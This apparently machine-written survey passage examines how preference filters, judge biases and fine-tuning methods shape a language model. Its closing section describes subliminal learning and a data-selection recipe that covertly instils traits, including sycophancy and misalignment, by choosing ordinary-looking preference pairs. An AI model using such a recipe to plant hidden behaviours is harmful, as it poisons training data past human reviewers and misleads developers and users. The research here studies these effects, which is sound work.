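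Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions, *UDA* (2025) found that judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38 percent lower to 90 percent higher than other judges did. This bias matters most when the candidates come from several models, including the judge. Self-preference can also work through style. Fein and colleagues measured how each reward model's scores correlated with a response's similarity to the writing of ten language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

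*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that could read both text and images by reversing the order of responses and, separately, lengthening them without changing their meaning. The judges were more vulnerable to added length than to order, which suggests that position is the smaller problem.

Instructing a labeller to avoid a bias doesn't reliably remove it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model labelled pairs under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Examples in a judge's prompt can also change how often it accepts responses. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that examples skewed towards acceptance raised a judge's acceptance rate on one set of video questions from about 55 percent with unskewed examples to 82 percent. An equal skew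 towards rejection had no such effect. If that judge were used as the filter, the higher keep rate would lower the maximum possible KL divergence from 0.59 to 0.20 nats, and most of the extra responses would be ones people had rejected.

A single accuracy figure can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a labeller. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four judges it compared, but not in the fourth, Skywork. It warns that accuracy against human labels can hide such differences. Human preferences can also be the wrong standard. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), preferred responses were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter for safety.

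### From a biased label to a biased model

Fine-tuning can transfer such a bias to the model. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) inserted known biases into answers and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biased answers that judges still scored highly. The tuned model reproduced the biases in its answers to 92 new questions. This experiment tests only the training step, since the researchers inserted the biases instead of relying on a filter to select them.

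To test the selection step, Shapira and colleagues took prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then applied best-of-n to another model's responses. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and less common on the rest, so an average over all prompts could hide both effects.

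Reinforcement learning on a biased score can change a model a lot, because training keeps rewarding the bias. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a score that favoured short answers made a model's responses 73 percent shorter within 100 steps, and the model's accuracy on validation problems fell by 17 points. One round of filtering can't change a model that much, because the keep rate limits how much more likely any response becomes.

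### What the remedies achieve

Adding judges reduces independent errors but can strengthen shared ones. If three judges each prefer the flattering response in 80 percent of mixed pairs, and their verdicts are otherwise independent, the majority prefers it in 90 percent. A panel needs judges with different biases, which is a reason to combine models from different developers. Even then, the developer filtering the data should measure the panel's preference for each trait.

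Comparing only responses of similar length prevents length from deciding the label, but it also removes any real quality difference that goes with length. In the running example, A, B and C are 400, 200 and 100 tokens long, so every matched pair consists of two identical answers and the labels carry no information. If the developer also samples pairs at random and discards the unmatched ones, the target becomes proportional to p², because common answers are more likely to be matched. The probability of A then falls from 0.2 to 0.105, although the labeller prefers it. Sampling until every response has a partner avoids this second problem.

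Another approach is to correct the labeller. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances a reward model's training data by length and adds a length penalty to its training loss. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained reward models on extra pairs in which the version with the exaggerated trait was labelled worse. The average gap between the models' and people's preference for the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but the models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

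Fein and colleagues removed the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. They tested the correction under best-of-64 selection, which a filter might use. On mathematics problems, the average correlation between score and length for the same prompt fell in size from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. For sycophancy, the method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as reducing agreement with right ones.

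Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Confidence did not rise and accuracy did not fall without the penalty. The team reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of replacing it with another.

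They prove that this can't be determined from scores on a fixed set of test responses, and recommend selecting or training with the corrected reward and then measuring several traits in the result. This is easy to do for a preference filter, because the kept responses are available before any training starts.

### Ties and small margins

Many developers discard pairs that the labeller can't separate, since picking a winner at random adds only noise. Dropping these pairs changes the target even if all the other labels stay the same. In the running example, 38 percent of pairs contain two identical answers. If the filter discards these and keeps the winner of each remaining pair, the keep probabilities of A, B and C are 0.67, 0.25 and 0.17.

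| Pairs used | Target for A, B, C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.308, 0.500, 0.192 | 0.549 |
| All pairs, a quarter of labels flipped | 0.254, 0.500, 0.246 | 0.524 |
| Identical pairs dropped | 0.432, 0.403, 0.165 | 0.587 |
| Only pairs of equal length | 0.105, 0.658, 0.237 | 0.486 |

Dropping ties raises the win rate here, but part of the change is unrelated to quality. B loses probability because it is the most common answer and so ties with itself most often. Even if the labeller chose at random from every remaining pair, the muddled answer C would rise from 0.300 to 0.339 because it is rarer than B.

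A margin rule keeps a winner only if its score is well above the loser's. This removes the labels most likely to be wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a three-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 95 percent chance of winning. However, the rule also discards good responses that were paired with other good ones. Suppose the reward model never gives equal scores and the filter requires the winner to rank at least 50 percentile points above the loser among the base model's responses. The win rate is then 0.833, and the filter uses an average of eight samples for each response it keeps. Best-of-8 uses the same number of samples and reaches 0.889.

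Both rules also keep more data from prompts with varied responses. In the running example, the filter that drops ties keeps 31 percent of the samples. For a prompt where the base model gives the three answers with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the same filter keeps only 9 percent.

### How filtering changes the mix of prompts

If prompt x makes up a share p(x) of the samples and the filter keeps a fraction α(x) of its responses, its share of the training set is

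p(x)α(x) / Σ_x′ p(x′)α(x′).

If two equally common types of prompt have keep rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the first type makes up 90 percent of the filtered training set. Keeping the winner of every pair, or the best of n responses to every prompt, avoids this shift because the keep rate is the same for every type of prompt. Correctness checks, fixed score thresholds, margins and tie rules usually cause it.

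Zhang and Ranganath average the gain over the original prompts, so Theorem 5.2 does not show the shift. Suppose that filtering raises the target's win rate by 2 points on the first type of prompt and by 10 on the second. The theorem gives an average gain of 6 points, but the average over the training set, where 90 percent of the examples are of the first type, is only 2.8. Each prompt keeps its own target, but a real model shares its parameters across prompts, so the first type has most of the influence on training.

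Keep rates differ widely between problems. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) sampled solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found that the model almost always solved about 40 percent of the problems and almost never solved about 18 percent. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 solutions to each of 100 counting problems from a 4-billion-parameter model and kept every distinct correct one. The 34 hard problems, which the model had solved at most once in eight earlier attempts, supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept solutions. The model produced no correct solution to five of the problems.

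The drift also appears in vision-language models. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) had such models solve mathematics problems with pictures, then trained them on their correct solutions. The original problems were balanced across five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level supplied 51.1 percent of the kept solutions and the hardest almost none. Over five rounds, problems the model already solved every time took up a growing share of the data.

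Training only on easy problems can limit what the model learns. Chaudhry found that training on correct solutions to a mix of easy and hard problems gave 3.7 points higher test accuracy than using easy problems alone, with the same number of prompts and samples. The result is only suggestive, since rerunning the evaluation on a different machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Removing the problems that the model had always or never solved in eight attempts did not help, so dropping the easiest prompts isn't a dependable substitute for getting more solutions to the hard ones.

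### Keeping hard prompts in the data

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of responses per prompt. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) keeps one randomly chosen correct response per question, so that a few easy questions don't fill the dataset. The choice has to be random because keeping the shortest correct response, for example, would add a preference for brevity.

Capping the number of responses kept per prompt only partly restores the balance. With eight samples per prompt and keep rates of 0.9 for easier prompts and 0.1 for harder ones, a cap of four lowers the easier prompts' share of the kept data from 90 to 83 percent. A cap of one lowers it to 64 percent, because 43 percent of the harder prompts have no correct response among their eight samples.

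Guo and colleagues compared several remedies on a 7-billion-parameter model, using eight samples per problem. Ordinary self-training raised the model's average score on three benchmarks from 31.2 to 41.0. The score was 41.8 with a cap of four responses per problem, and 42.5 with extra samples for problems that had more failures. It was 42.8 when they repeated the responses to harder problems until every solved problem appeared equally often. Repetition has the same effect as weighting each response by 1/α(x), which restores the original mix among the solved prompts. But it adds no new solutions, and the team notes that too much repetition can cause overfitting.

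Sampling more responses can recover problems that repetition can't. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples in stages of 2, 10 and 100 responses, keeping the later stages for harder problems. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 2 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the first stage and a 68 percent chance over all three. The later stages take much more compute, and some problems will still have no correct response. *Aryabhata* (2025), on a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam, sets aside the questions with no correct answer in four attempts and uses them later for reinforcement learning.

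Developers can also add solutions that the model didn't write. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, added a reference solution for every problem that a model had failed to solve. This improved results across the models and sample sizes they tested, even with only one or two samples per problem, where ordinary self-training had made the models worse. They also tried giving the model hints, such as the final answer or the first steps of a solution, and sampling again. Besides changing the mix of prompts, both methods add responses that don't follow the base model's distribution for the original prompt, so the limits based on the keep rate don't apply to those responses.

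Some filters are designed to favour difficult prompts. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) showed experts in Islamic thought three models' responses to each prompt and discarded the prompt if all three were satisfactory. The experts then wrote or edited answers to the remaining prompts. This concentrates their work on the models' failures, but the remaining prompts don't represent what users usually ask.

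When the categories of prompt are known in advance, a quota can keep their shares fixed. *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) selected 5 percent of each of four subsets of a preference dataset, instead of the top 5 percent overall. Within each subset, the filter can still favour some prompts over others.

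## Fitting the model to the kept responses

The filter, the labeller and the prompts determine the distribution of the kept responses. Fine-tuning then trains the model to match that distribution, but small datasets, repeated passes over the data and the sampling settings can all make the model's outputs differ from it.

### Why maximum likelihood aims at the target

With unlimited kept responses, the average loss equals the target's entropy plus KL(target‖q), where q is the distribution of the model being trained. The entropy, −Σ_y target(y|x) ln target(y|x), measures how varied the target's responses are. It does not depend on q, so training can lower only the KL term.

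In the running example, keeping winners gives A, B and C target probabilities of 0.308, 0.500 and 0.192. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of this target, 1.026 nats. The base model, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, starts with a loss of 1.073 nats, so perfect training lowers the loss by 0.047 nats, the KL divergence found earlier. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, each gradient step changes a score in proportion to the answer's target probability minus its current probability. This difference starts at +0.108 for A, zero for B and −0.108 for C, and shrinks as the model approaches the target.

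Keeping the winner of each pair never moves the target more than 0.193 nats from the base model, which limits the drop in loss on fresh winners to 0.193 nats per response. For a 200-token response, that is less than 0.001 nats per token, too little to see on an ordinary loss curve. If the loss on the training responses falls by much more than this limit, the model is memorizing them, or the sampling settings have changed the distribution as described below.

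A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, because the loss measures only how close the model is to the target. Zhang and Ranganath describe this by saying that fine-tuning on winners lacks "win rate-correspondence". For example, a model that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.201 on the winners, higher than the untrained base model's, yet it wins 64.4 percent of the time.

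### Small datasets, limited capacity and repeated passes

With 20 kept responses to the example prompt, the share of A in the data has a standard error of 10 percentage points, about as large as the 10.8 points that the filter adds. Real datasets often have only one kept response per prompt. A model can then learn the labeller's preferences only from what the kept responses to many prompts have in common.

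Pooling works badly if the model can't tell apart prompts that need different treatment. Suppose the base model answers half the time with a list and half the time in prose, and the labeller always prefers lists for one type of prompt and prose for another. Keeping winners produces a target with 75 percent lists for one type and 25 percent for the other, and a predicted win rate of 0.625. A model that can't distinguish the two types will minimize its loss by averaging the targets. It will still write lists half the time, with a win rate of 0.5.

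Repeated passes over the data also make the model's responses less varied, which win rate on the training prompts doesn't measure. If a model trains on many prompts like the one in the example, each with one kept response, until it always gives that response, its average win rate on those prompts is still 0.549, because the memorized responses occur in the target proportions. But its average KL divergence from the base model is 1.07 nats instead of 0.047, because it now gives only one response to each prompt.

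In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained two models for about ten passes over a set of long mathematics solutions, and the entropy of the models' output dropped sharply after each pass. To limit this, their method stops pushing up a token's probability once it is 28 percent higher than under a recent copy of the model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method averaged 47.0 on mathematics tests, compared with 48.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 61.3 on tests in other areas, compared with 57.9. Most of the second difference came from an instruction-following test, where ordinary fine-tuning cut the score from 73.9 to 54.4 and the new method left it at 73.0. A model's own filtered responses should do less damage than this dataset, because they are closer to what the model already writes.

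### Training on unfiltered samples

If a filter keeps every response, the target is the distribution that produced the samples. This distribution matches the model's own only if the developer samples at temperature 1 without truncation. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

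Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If the three answers in the example were single tokens, a temperature of 0.7 would change their probabilities from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.154, 0.571 and 0.275. A model fine-tuned on these samples would give those probabilities at temperature 1. If the developer then served it at 0.7, the sharpening would apply twice and the probability of the clear answer A would fall to 0.102. The fine-tuned model has to run at temperature 1 without truncation to reproduce the target, because the target already includes the effects of the sampling settings.

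These effects can be large and useful. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned the same model on those solutions. They removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and did not check whether the programs worked. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, rose from 42.4 to 55.3 percent. On the hard problems, its pass@5, the share solved at least once in five attempts, rose from 31.1 to 54.1 percent. Pass@1 improved for all six models in the study, by 2.1 to 12.9 points.

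Changing the original model's temperature had much less effect. Its pass@1 stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 percent across all the temperatures tested. The team explains this by distinguishing two kinds of position in code. After "if n ==", only one token may be right, and sampling any other could introduce a bug. At the start of a function, several different approaches may work. A low temperature reduces errors at the first kind of position but limits the choice of approach at the second, and a high temperature does the reverse. Fine-tuning on truncated, high-temperature samples can reduce errors while preserving variety, because truncation removes the wrong tokens where one token dominates and leaves several where several are plausible.

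They derive this from the loss at a single token. Up to a constant, it is

−ln(kept mass) + (1 − T) × entropy + T × KL,

where the kept mass is the probability that the model gives to the tokens that survive truncation, the entropy is a generalized (Rényi) entropy over those tokens, and the KL term measures how far the model has drifted from the original one on the same tokens. At temperature 1 without truncation, the first two terms vanish and the original model already has the lowest possible loss. At any other settings, those terms move the model even though nobody has selected anything.

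To test whether the training programs had to be correct, the team sampled at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62 percent of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many of the rest broke down into multilingual gibberish. Training on these outputs still raised pass@1 from 42.4 to 48.1 percent, provided that the team used truncation when sampling from the fine-tuned model. The benefit may be specific to code, since the larger models' performance on benchmarks in other areas stayed roughly the same.

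A developer who changes the sampling settings and also filters the samples can't credit the filter for an improvement without a control model trained on the same number of unfiltered samples drawn at the same settings. This applies to methods such as *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee, 2026), in which a model checks its own solutions for consistency, factual accuracy and correctness, then trains on those that pass every vote. The method improved pass@1 in mathematics, science and code without reference answers.

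Correctness does matter in other settings. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports that a lenient filter erased the gain from self-training on code. With a filter that tested whether programs behaved correctly, the gain was roughly proportional to the share of correct programs in the data. The main experiment had only 25 test tasks, but the same pattern appeared on a separate benchmark with at least 150 problems per comparison. Unfiltered data even halved an agent's average score in the earlier daVinci-Agency experiment.

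### Does fine-tuning reach its predicted win rate?

Zhang and Ranganath compared the win rates their theorems predict with those that training achieves. They used Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and two public preference datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's HH (helpfulness and harmlessness) data.

1. They fine-tuned Pythia on all of a dataset's responses, preferred or not, to get the initial model.
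2. They trained another copy of Pythia as a judge, which read each pair in both orders. It agreed with the original labels on 68.8 percent of test comparisons.
3. They made the judge more decisive by multiplying its log-odds by five, which turns a 60 percent preference into 88 percent.
4. They relabelled the dataset with this judge and treated its preferences as the truth.
5. They trained the initial model by fine-tuning on winners, by direct preference optimization (DPO) and by reinforcement learning with PPO. The same judge then compared each result with the initial model on 100 test prompts.

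On OpenAssistant, fine-tuning on winners came close to its predicted win rate, as did DPO when a large β kept it close to the initial model. Reinforcement learning and DPO with a small β fell well short of their predictions. Standard reinforcement learning won 62.1, 64.0, 66.7 and 58.5 percent of comparisons at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, although in theory a smaller β should always help, because it lets the model concentrate on the responses the judge prefers most. Errors in the reward model did not cause the shortfall, since giving PPO the judge's true preferences made the results worse.

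The team also varied the reinforcement learning objective, β and the source of the preferences, testing 72 combinations across the two datasets. Win rates ranged from 33.8 to 70.5 percent, and no objective was consistently best. The final training loss predicted the win rate far better than any of these choices. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that successful optimization matters more than the ideal target. In theory, they rank reinforcement learning first, DPO second and fine-tuning on winners last, but ranking the methods by ease of optimization reverses the order.

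The experiment is small. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as 5 percentage points, and larger models may be easier to optimize. The comparison also favours fine-tuning on winners because its target is never more than 0.193 nats from the starting model, while reinforcement learning with a small β has a much more distant target. A result close to the prediction for the winner rule doesn't show that fine-tuning would match a stricter filter's target equally well.

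### Reweighting the kept responses

Filtered fine-tuning is closely related to REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method in reinforcement learning. REINFORCE samples a response from the current model and moves the parameters in the direction r(x,y) ∇ ln q(y|x), which raises the response's probability in proportion to its reward. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that methods like RAFT are the special case of REINFORCE in which every reward is 1 or 0.

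When training begins, the average REINFORCE step for a prompt is the filtered fine-tuning step multiplied by the keep rate. After that, filtered fine-tuning keeps using the base model's responses and stops at the target, but REINFORCE draws new responses, so an answer that has become more common is rewarded more often and keeps becoming more common. In the example, with average preference as the reward, REINFORCE would continue until the model always gave answer A.

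*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) relates maximum likelihood on the kept responses to expected reward through a lower bound. If the base model gives a response probability p, the fitted model gives it probability q, and its reward is r, then the fitted model's expected reward is the average of r × q/p over the base model's responses. Because t is at least 1 + ln t for any positive t, the expected reward is at least the average of r × (1 + ln(q/p)) over the same responses. When r is 1 for kept responses and 0 for the rest, maximizing this bound is the same as maximum likelihood on the kept responses. The bound is exact when q equals p and loosens as q moves away from p.

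Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted fine-tuning tightens the bound by multiplying each kept response's log-likelihood by the ratio of its probability under a more recent model to its probability under the model that wrote it. Suppose the model in the example has already reached the winner target. Weighting the same winners by the ratio of that target to the base model raises A from 0.308 to 0.432, with no new samples or labels. They report 66.7 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Xiong and colleagues, whose comparison appears below, left this benchmark out because having so few problems makes it too noisy.

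*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) instead multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives it, so unlikely tokens have less influence. On one mathematics dataset, this method, called dynamic fine-tuning, gave Qwen2.5-Math models gains several times larger than standard fine-tuning did. However, the method no longer fits the model to the target distribution. If the answers in the example were single tokens, the weighted objective would be highest when the model always gave B, the most common answer among the winners, and the win rate would fall back to 0.5. Dynamic fine-tuning suits data with one good answer per prompt better than data where the proportions of different answers reflect the labeller's preferences.

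### Learning from the rejected responses

A developer can also lower the probability of the losers. The obvious objective adds the winners' log-likelihood and subtracts the losers', but it has no maximum. In the example, C makes up 19.2 percent of the winners and 40.8 percent of the losers, so the objective increases without limit as the probability of C approaches zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity. Giving the losers less weight avoids this problem, unless the weight is above 0.47. At a weight of 0.3, the best model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.401, 0.500 and 0.099.

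*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the weight change during training. Its method, TOPR, treats good responses as ordinary fine-tuning does, but multiplies the push against each bad response by q/p, capped at 1, where q is the response's current probability and p is its probability when sampled. The push therefore weakens as the model becomes less likely to write the response. In a test on school mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B, plain REINFORCE degraded badly as the model moved away from the one that had written the data, and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better than both but fell well short of TOPR. With several rounds of training and careful data selection, TOPR brought 8-billion-parameter models up to the performance of a 70-billion-parameter one.

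DPO trains on pairs. For a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻, it minimizes

−ln σ( β ln[q(y⁺|x)/p(y⁺|x)] − β ln[q(y⁻|x)/p(y⁻|x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Its ideal solution is the exponential tilt that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also aims for. But the loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so, as Le Roux and colleagues note, it can fall while the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. Zhang and Ranganath construct two models with DPO losses of 0.59 and 0.64. The one with the lower loss has a slightly lower win rate, 0.69 against 0.70, and lies slightly further from the base model. They recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by measured win rate.

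The next table shows where each method would settle in the running example, given unlimited labelled pairs from the base model and perfect optimization.

| Method | A, B, C | Win rate | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood on winners | 0.308, 0.500, 0.192 | 0.549 | 0.047 |
| Winners, minus losers at weight 0.3 | 0.401, 0.500, 0.099 | 0.590 | 0.168 |
| Winners, importance-weighted once | 0.432, 0.456, 0.112 | 0.597 | 0.181 |
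| TOPR, rewards of 1 and −1 | 0.535, 0.356, 0.109 | 0.625 | 0.295 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.558, 0.352, 0.091 | 0.634 | 0.340 |
| REINFORCE without a KL penalty | 1, 0, 0 | 0.770 | 1.609 |

All of these methods can get more out of the same labels than fine-tuning on winners does, but they move the model further from the base model. Fine-tuning on winners also guarantees that no response becomes more than twice as likely, and these methods don't. TOPR, for example, makes A 2.7 times as likely.

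### Filtered fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

How much of this advantage remains in practice depends on the optimization. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They used 1,024 problems in each iteration, and for RAFT and GRPO they sampled four responses per problem from the current model. They tuned each method separately and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks.

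| Method | What it trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Nothing | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct responses | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct responses, with clipped importance weights | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs of better and worse responses | 48.8 | not reported |
| Reinforce | All responses, rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | All responses, with a second network to estimate rewards | 52.5 | 26.9 |
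| GRPO | All responses, scored relative to others for the same prompt | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | As Reinforce, minus prompts with all responses right or all wrong | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT roughly matched PPO on the Qwen model and beat iterative DPO. RAFT++ corrects for changes in the model since sampling. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and limits that ratio. It came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. Without the limit, the weighted version did worse than plain RAFT.

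RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of RAFT++'s output had fallen much faster than GRPO's, so the model was trying fewer different approaches. A looser upper limit on the importance ratio kept the entropy higher and improved the later results, which supports the idea that falling entropy slowed RAFT++'s progress. Wrong responses seem to be useful mainly because training against them keeps the model from settling too early on a few solutions.

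In tests on the Llama model, the largest improvement to Reinforce came from dropping prompts where all the sampled responses were wrong. GRPO does this automatically because it subtracts the prompt's average reward from each response's reward, which leaves zero when all the rewards are equal. RAFT also drops these prompts, since it keeps only correct responses. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over plain Reinforce to this filtering.

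Xiong and colleagues' results are less favourable to training on rejected responses than Le Roux and colleagues' are, but Xiong and colleagues drew fresh samples in every iteration, whereas TOPR is meant for taking many training steps on one batch. In that setting, discarding the failures wastes most of the sampling, especially on hard problems with few correct responses. When fresh samples take little compute to generate, the checker is reliable and the training run is short, filtered fine-tuning loses little performance by leaving out the rejected responses.

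### Filtering out what the model already fits

*TailSFT*, published in August 2026, filters during training to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, where the model learns nothing from a problem unless at least one of its sampled responses succeeds. The method is therefore designed to raise pass@16, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts, even if pass@1 falls.

Before training, the developer records the starting model's loss on every response in the dataset. In each training batch, the method drops a set fraction of the responses, those whose loss has fallen most since the start, and takes a gradient step on the rest. It uses no labeller. Whether a response is kept depends on what the model has learned so far, so it doesn't have the fixed keep probability that Lemma G.2 requires.

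The running example shows why it makes sense to measure progress from the base model. Suppose the ideal target is the earlier target for "everything except C", with A at 0.286 and B at 0.714, each 1.43 times as likely as in the base model. If a small dataset happens to contain five As and five Bs, maximum likelihood moves both to 0.5. A rule that stops training on each answer once it is 1.43 times as likely as it was at the start reaches the ideal target despite the unrepresentative data. For targets of this form, the paper proves that a well-chosen stopping factor covers the good responses at least as well as standard fine-tuning or the best fixed probability threshold.

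The team tested the method on OLMo-3 7B, using existing instruction data for mathematics and code rather than the model's own responses. Compared with standard fine-tuning, pass@16 rose in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, while pass@1 rose in nine and fell in nine. The largest gain was on a test of predicting a program's output, where pass@16 rose from 24.2 to 41.0 percent. On another coding benchmark, pass@16 fell from 86.0 to 83.2 percent.

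A developer can estimate in advance whether TailSFT is likely to help. The developer takes the problems that the base model solves sometimes but not reliably, and compares the total estimated pass@16 that standard fine-tuning loses on some of them with the total it gains on others. In the 11 cases where the losses were larger, TailSFT improved pass@16 on these problems in ten and left it essentially unchanged in one.

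The benefit to pass@1 came after reinforcement learning. The team ran GRPO from five matched pairs of models, and the TailSFT version scored higher every time, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, one TailSFT model scored lower than the standard one before GRPO, 51.4 percent to 53.0, but higher afterward, 73.5 to 69.6. Zhu and colleagues found a similar reversal with their limit on token probabilities. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the limit scored a point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning and 0.9 points higher after it. A developer who plans further training should therefore compare fine-tuned models on pass@16 or a similar measure of variety, as well as on single-attempt scores.

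## Traits the rule did not ask for, and how to check for them

Fine-tuning on selected responses can change behaviours that none of those responses contain. The target distribution covers only the prompts in the training set, but the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Small updates in the same direction over thousands of examples can therefore change how it responds on other subjects. Researchers have produced such changes deliberately, and their methods suggest how a developer can look for accidental ones.

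### Subliminal learning

The best-known case, which Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025, involves no preference labels. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the team fine-tuned a second model, the student, on only those lists, without the system prompt. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

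The effect can depend on the student's base model. Stanford's reading-group slides, *Subliminal Effects* (2026), repeat a finding from the original paper that lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to a student built on the same model but not to one built on Qwen2.5. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that 10,000 lists were enough when training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, while full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's parameters, needed up to a million.

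The target formula explains part of this. The lists follow p(y|x,s), the teacher's distribution given the system prompt s, while the student trains on the prompt x alone. It is therefore trained to continue number lists as if it had the system prompt. The formula doesn't predict that the student will also talk about owls.

### Selecting ordinary pairs with a hidden instruction

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) got similar effects purely by selecting data. Their method, logit-linear selection, generates no text and changes no labels. It uses an existing preference dataset, a model to select examples from it, and a system prompt s that describes some behaviour.

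1. For each prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, compute the score

 [ln p(y⁺|x,s) − ln p(y⁻|x,s)] − [ln p(y⁺|x) − ln p(y⁻|x)].

2. Adjust the scores for length and keep the pairs with the highest.
3. Remove pairs that are directly related to the behaviour.
4. Train a student on the remaining pairs without the system prompt.

The score measures how much the instruction strengthens the selecting model's preference for y⁺ over y⁻. A pair about household budgets can score high under an instruction to love elephants, for reasons that nobody reading the pair would notice.

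*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, a lecture by one of the team (Shetty, 2026), describes experiments that used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to select pairs from Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants. The team kept the top tenth of the pairs. In the favourite-animal experiment, they removed every example that mentioned the animal, then sampled 100 answers to each of ten general-knowledge prompts. One student's answer about personal budgeting included a warning about the "elephant in the bushes". In the foreign-language experiment, the team kept only English examples, but students still answered in the other language. A third experiment used an instruction describing an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity, and students trained on the pairs it selected gave more answers that a judge model considered misaligned. The effects also appeared in students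 from other model families.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a random control. They shortened the Tulu responses to 20 tokens, which left 740,000 usable pairs. They then had OLMo-2-1B-Instruct score the pairs under two instructions, one to be sycophantic and one to be evil. For each instruction, they trained five students on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs, or 3.4 percent of the total. They trained control students on 25,000 random pairs.

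The sycophancy measure was a student's accuracy on 500 factual questions when the user tentatively suggested the right answer, minus its accuracy when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one. The misalignment measure was the number of harmful but coherent answers to 35 open-ended questions. Selection increased the intended trait compared with both the untrained models and the random controls, including in students built on Llama and Qwen models. Since the control pairs came from the same pool and the training was the same, the difference from the controls must come from which pairs the score picked.

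### How weak correlations add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain these results with a regularity in language models' probabilities. To a good approximation, the log-probability of a response is the inner product of two lists of numbers:

ln p(y|x,s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(x,y)⟩.

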